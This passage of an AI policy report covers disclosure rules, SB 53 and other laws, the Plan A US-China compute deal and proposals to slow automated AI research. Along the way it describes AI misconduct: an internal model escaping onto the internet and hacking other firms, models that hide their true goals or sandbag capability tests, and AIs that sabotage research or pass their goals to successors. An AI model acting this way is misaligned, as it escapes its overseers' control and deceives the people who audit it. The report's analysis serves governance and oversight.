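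The plan separates the data centres that run finished models for customers from those that develop new ones. American and Chinese auditors would monitor the development sites, which companies would still own and operate. Any member of the public could buy computing time there and get the same access as the company's researchers, for example to run experiments on a partly trained model.

To stop model weights from leaking, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. People would bid for this capacity, and a copy of everything sent out would go into a public database. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, sending them out would use the entire capacity for almost 12 days.

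The authors' main argument for disclosure is that it would lead to better rules. Officials who want technical advice about the newest systems now have to rely on employees of the companies they would be regulating. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check a safety case against the same evidence its writers had. Many more people could also work on alignment with the latest models.

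Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers think AI is safer when it reasons in text that people can read, but each company has a reason to look for more powerful methods that make the reasoning unreadable, since a competitor might find them first. A company would gain much less from such a method if it had to share it immediately. Recording every step of training would also make it hard for companies or governments to build hidden loyalties into a model.

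A METR employee who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence says the work is much harder without this access. For a recent report on risks at several AI companies, METR had to show that each of its questions was relevant to misalignment, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the material, and when a wider group saw it, they raised considerations that the first group had missed. The writer still expects to have to settle for outside auditing, because total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China.

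The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that publishing all US research would still have these benefits if the US acted alone, but makes more sense as part of an international deal. How much the US would lose by publishing depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. For a purely domestic policy, the authors would focus publication requirements on safety research.

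### What disclosure would have changed in AI 2027

Each proposal answers a particular failure in the scenario.

| Measure | Failure in AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Disclosing major new capabilities | The public learns about Agent-4 only through a leak |
| Publishing training goals | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls what goals the AIs have |
| Publishing safety cases | The President has only OpenBrain's word that its AIs are obedient |
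| Protecting whistleblowers | Security vetting sidelines staff who might speak up |
| Interviews and speed-up reports | Officials dismiss the early acceleration and take it seriously only at 25x |
| Joint Select Committee | Congress is poorly informed and issues subpoenas only after the leak |
| Total research transparency | Few people can examine the evidence about Agent-4, which the committee finds inconclusive |

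Some of these disclosures would have helped less than others. A published list of intended goals would not have exposed Agent-4, whose actual goals were different. Officials already knew about the early speed-up, so a single report of it might not have prompted them to act. A series of reports showing it increasing every month would have been harder to ignore. Safety cases look more useful, because outside researchers could have started examining the evidence before the company had a superhuman AI researcher to defend.

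### Would it help rivals and China?

AI companies have good reason to protect their methods. The AI Futures Project itself says much of China's progress comes from copying the abilities of American models and using algorithms Americans discovered.

The TIME op-ed would limit how much disclosure helps rivals by asking companies to reveal that they have reached a capability, but not how. Rivals would still learn that the capability is achievable. The Institute for Progress says that leading companies in both countries probably already understand most of the general technical measurements it wants published. It would withhold the newest breakthroughs where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. It would keep technical disclosures voluntary and legally require only information about managing risk.

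These replies don't work for total research transparency, which deliberately reveals the methods. The authors very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside sealed sites. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret AI projects, and because the deal with China would slow the discovery of new algorithms.

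Readers of *AI 2040* raised two problems that remain. Nobody can take back a published technique if the policy turns out to be a mistake, and people could use new techniques to make existing models with public weights dangerously capable. A slowdown in new discoveries would reduce the second risk but not remove it. Both are good reasons to start with disclosures that don't reveal methods.

Marsh points out, however, that data centres secure enough to keep out foreign spies would also make it easier to hide an intelligence explosion from everyone else.

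### Does disclosure matter if nobody can stop anything?

The race ending of AI 2027 is the best example of information failing to change a decision. The committee has the safety team's memo and the public knows about Agent-4, but the committee keeps using it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the US needs more than California's disclosure law. It quotes the sentence "Transparency alone is insufficient" from an expert report on AI regulation that the governor commissioned after the veto of SB 1047.

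Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency partly because they thought it had fewer downsides than other regulation and could win wider support. Transparency can also prompt people with power to act. In AI 2027, a leak leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee, which would have reversed its decision to continue if two members had switched their votes. Earlier and better evidence might have persuaded them to do so.

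But disclosure works only if it persuades the right people in time, and in their later work the authors no longer treat it as sufficient. In its 2025 post, the AI Futures Project says companies should refrain from developing or deploying better AIs when their safety cases are too weak, but doesn't say who would make them do so. In AI 2040, governments use what they see to decide what to ban, and the project's proposals for the US include auditors who enforce limits.

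### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the main disclosure law in the US. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls it the country's first enforceable framework for the most advanced AI. Its requirements began to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law also covers incident reporting and whistleblowers.

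California's SB 53 is weaker on internal models, which matter most in AI 2027. Legislators removed risk assessments of these models from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but the Institute for Progress found that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

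SB 53 protects employees who report lawbreaking or a catastrophic danger, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would set a lower threshold, covering any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken the law. It would also override contracts that waive these rights. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that, to protect trade secrets, the bill would cover reports to the government or within the company but not to the media. It would therefore not have protected the whistleblower in AI 2027, who goes to the *New York Times*.

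Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. By then, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that also covered contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

Other bills would bring the government closer to getting the reports on research speed that the authors want. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models with a demonstrated ability to materially accelerate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Neither had become law when the Institute for Progress reviewed them in August. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go beyond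 disclosure and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, mainly to regulators rather than the public. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). How far the Act applies to companies' internal work is disputed. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the testing of AI agents inside companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*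 (October 2026).

In the US, publishing training goals and reporting research speed-ups are both still voluntary. METR's access to Anthropic was also voluntary, which is why the company could redact what it showed. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share more with outside assessors, including how they divide their computing power and whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are. It doubts that any company will do this alone, because openness puts the company at a disadvantage against competitors that don't disclose the same information.

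## What limits on automated AI research do the authors propose?

The authors want governments to set the limits, because a company that slows its research on its own loses even more ground to its rivals than one that is alone in publishing its safety evidence. Their most ambitious proposal is Plan A in *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In August they proposed simpler rules that the US could adopt by itself.

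### Plan A: a deal between countries that expect cheating

In the scenario, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it cannot control AI research while it is racing China, so it proposes joint rules. China accepts because it shares many American worries about AI and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both cheat whenever they can. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They would also build a registry of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would use sales records to find the rest. Nearly all the chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could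 inspect.

The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Engineers would also convert existing data centres so that the facilities could run only approved models. Companies could then keep serving customers but couldn't train new models.

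In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. It later resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI matches top human experts, and spend years using those systems to work on alignment inside secured data centres. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator. Progress is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

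The authors don't want to go much slower than this. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could eventually build a dangerous system in secret, though they calculate it would need more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which makes secret projects easier, and arms control agreements tend to break down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer a full shutdown. He argues in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. The authors are sympathetic to a shutdown but think it would be harder to agree on and less stable.

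### What if the deal collapses?

Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the authors see a roughly 48% chance of their agreement collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a collapse could leave the world worse off than if nobody had made the agreement.

Plan A holds back algorithms but lets computing power grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, a takeoff that would once have lasted a year would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the takeoff would run 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster and take about 14 hours. Anyone breaking the deal could also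 use all the algorithms that researchers had published and governments had banned.

The authors propose mutually assured compute destruction. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country regularly sent them encrypted messages.

Davidson doubts that a country could detect cheating and respond within days, but he worries most about whether it would choose to respond. A country that destroyed the cheat's data centres would lose its own. The chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, since they could quickly replace the data centres, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it would discourage a country from punishing the cheat.

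Davidson suggests limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. This has drawbacks, because algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that don't. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall. But a good reason to start with fewer chips is that governments could add more later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips and factories they had already paid for.

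He also worries that Plan A would bring China close to the US in both chips and algorithms, which would leave China much stronger if the race resumed. He still supports the plan's basic logic.

### The industry asks for a way to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal model had attacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

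A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and lists the signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

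The signatories did not say what the tools should be. The AI Futures Project suggests some in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposals it spent most of a week developing and calls tentative. The project defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when companies develop AI above a given capability level. It proposes starting with the rule that is easiest to apply and moving towards rules that are better but harder to run well.

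### Four ways to slow US research

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including internal ones. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and to leave any other chips idle. The authors think the government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation. Companies could partly get around it by stockpiling AI-generated data for later training, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, but they could not legally train new models. The authors see the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

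A longer-lasting option would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to uses other than improving capabilities. In the authors' example, at least 70% goes to external inference and at least 25% to safety research that companies publish, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Outside auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check the figures. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough without the audits.

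A company could cheat by having a customer generate training data and send it back, or by training on its records of customers' conversations, so the authors would ban both. Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and the company knows far more about the work than a regulator does. Publication removes the need to tell safety research from ordinary research, because a company that used its safety share for ordinary research would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results.

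If companies had to publish too much, though, they would keep their newest code out of the safety work, which could make it less useful. The authors would therefore exempt code that reveals a model's design and start with a 5% safety share, so that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. They would raise the share to 25% once the rules worked. Even then, they assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would.

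The government would adjust these shares based on how the companies' internal models perform on tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. Auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having other AIs search the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

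The authors suggest that the government could allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research, instead of setting shares. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has its superhuman coder in March and superintelligence in December. Under this rule, the coder could not have started on AI research until December.

The public would usually get a model before the company could use it for research, the reverse of what happens in AI 2027. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. To enforce it, auditors would have to judge whether a model's activity counted as AI research. Companies could dispute what counts or abuse exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work. The authors would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

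The nine-month rule allows faster progress at first than minimum shares do, but slows it more later, when the authors think time is most valuable. They would use only one of the two, and would prefer a well-run version of their last option to either.

One option is to limit risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company. They would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a cap. Companies could then move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, while a limit on computing power or an age limit would not require it to do so. Companies could game this system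 by persuading the assessors that a dangerous model is safe. The authors expect companies to try, and think it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist the pressure.

### How much risk is 1% a month?

As an example, the authors suggest a cap of roughly 1% a month for each company. They assume that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at almost every cognitive task. They suppose that this pace would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40% without letting China get ahead.

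With three companies, the total risk depends heavily on how long the rules last. If each company incurs a 1% risk every month and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* months safely is 0.99 to the power of 3*n*. The total risk is about 40% after 17 months, 60% after 30 and 75% after 46.

The example therefore works only if the takeoff lasts about as long as it would have without regulation, but regulation is meant to make it last longer. If the US slowed down by a year and the takeoff took 30 months, the cap would have to be about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. At 1% a month, a takeoff lasting just under four years would be as dangerous as the unregulated one.

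The 1% is an average. The authors would set a higher maximum for any one month because they think the early stages of a takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones. They would also adjust the target in response to China's actions. A limit on the total would fit their aim better than any fixed monthly figure. They admit that even 1% is enormously high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

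### When should limits start?

The whole team is confident that strict limits would be good from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onwards. In August, their median forecasts for reaching it ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought strict limits would already be clearly good, while others thought the effect would be neutral or slightly positive.

Starting limits early would give regulators practice and set a precedent. Waiting is risky because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that companies have automated coding. But early limits mostly add time before the Automated Coder and less during the takeoff, so they help less if most of the danger comes later. They might also use up some of the lead over China.

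The authors wrote that strict limits should begin immediately if the Automated Coder was very near. In November they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and coding automation normally comes before that. By their reasoning, the case for starting the limits now is much stronger than it was in August.

They all support piloting moderate limits now. Their first choice is a minimum safety share of 5–20%, because it would do some good immediately and the details of publication need testing. If the government won't run pilots, they want it to at least choose auditors and agree on the auditors' access in advance.

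### Wouldn't China catch up?

The authors estimate that the US leads China by 4–8 months. They think China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies would have no new American models or algorithms to copy. The US could use that time and speed up again if China came close. China might also slow down, and a slower US could improve its security before building models that would be more dangerous if stolen.

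This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any American slowdown would let China win, but it doesn't justify a long slowdown. The authors say that domestic limits could gain at most a year or so if China didn't regulate too, while an international deal could gain years or possibly decades. The argument also assumes that officials would know how close China was and could restart in time. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo nevertheless now thinks the US should regulate first and then invite China to match it, whereas in Plan A the deal comes first and serious domestic regulation follows.

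### Could a government misuse the rules, or never adopt them?

A limit on computing power would apply equally to every large company. Risk assessments leave more room for abuse, because a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. Using the same assessors and weights for every company would help a little. The authors accept that risk assessment is more vulnerable to malice and incompetence than their other options, which is another reason to begin with rules that are easier to check.

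Plan A also needs unusual political will. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the odds of Plan A or something similar happening at 5–20%, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* thought that a government alarmed enough to make the deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies.

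In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends Plan A as a minimum standard for judging other proposals, and as something to have ready when a crisis makes drastic action possible. These reasons justify writing the plan, but they don't make its adoption likely. Kokotajlo thinks that even under Plan A there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Others question the need for any of this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread slowly enough for governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled their argument that preparing for AI as a normal technology is quite different from preparing for superintelligence, and asked what downsides Plan A would have if progress turned out to be slow. Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence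 soon should oppose Plan A.

If AI doesn't speed up research much, requiring companies to use older models for it would hinder them little, and the authors think sceptics might accept the rule for that reason. Minimum shares of computing power, however, would hold back research whether or not AI was accelerating it.

### Preparing without deciding

The Institute for Progress takes a more cautious position in its August 2026 report. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less evidence about how much this would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and acting only when a company crosses one. The government would encourage that company to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. This resembles the authors' minimum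 shares, but uses incentives instead of fixed percentages.

Its 23 measures are preparations that should be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. They include:

- at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would write guidelines on rapid AI progress
- a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with prizes, test sites and a fully verifiable data centre
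- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and copying of US models
- more investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The controls would strengthen the authors' reply about China by extending the US lead, and the verification work would bring an international deal closer. The report also warns that a government with no plan might react to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. But it does not propose imposing limits now, and a threshold that still needs careful analysis could come too late if the takeoff is as fast as the authors fear.

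### Could the companies agree among themselves?

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Pachocki's essay of 22 November came when an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic had unsettled many people in the industry. Pachocki suggested measuring AI by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before its later training. A lower perplexity means the model predicts better.

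The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on private code kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely options to choosing among 2.1. Under the proposal, companies would not pass an agreed limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

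On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a series of rising limits, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures but noted that each company tests on its own code, so scores from different companies aren't comparable. He also warned that a cap on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs and may be more dangerous. In his data, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score, about 0.904, but they rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

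That is a serious problem for using perplexity as the only measure. The AI Futures Project's proposal to test finished models would detect gains from later training, though companies could try to hide those too. Kaplan raised the idea of evaluators working inside the companies, which is close to what the authors want. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either OpenAI essay. In *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, The Information reports that Altman took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expects agreement to be difficult. The authors think a voluntary agreement could work for some of their options but would be very fragile, because one company leaving could send all the others back to racing.

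### How far have the US and China got?

Some diplomatic groundwork for an international agreement now exists. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

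Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). The two countries are still a long way from sharing a register of chips or inspecting each other's data centres.
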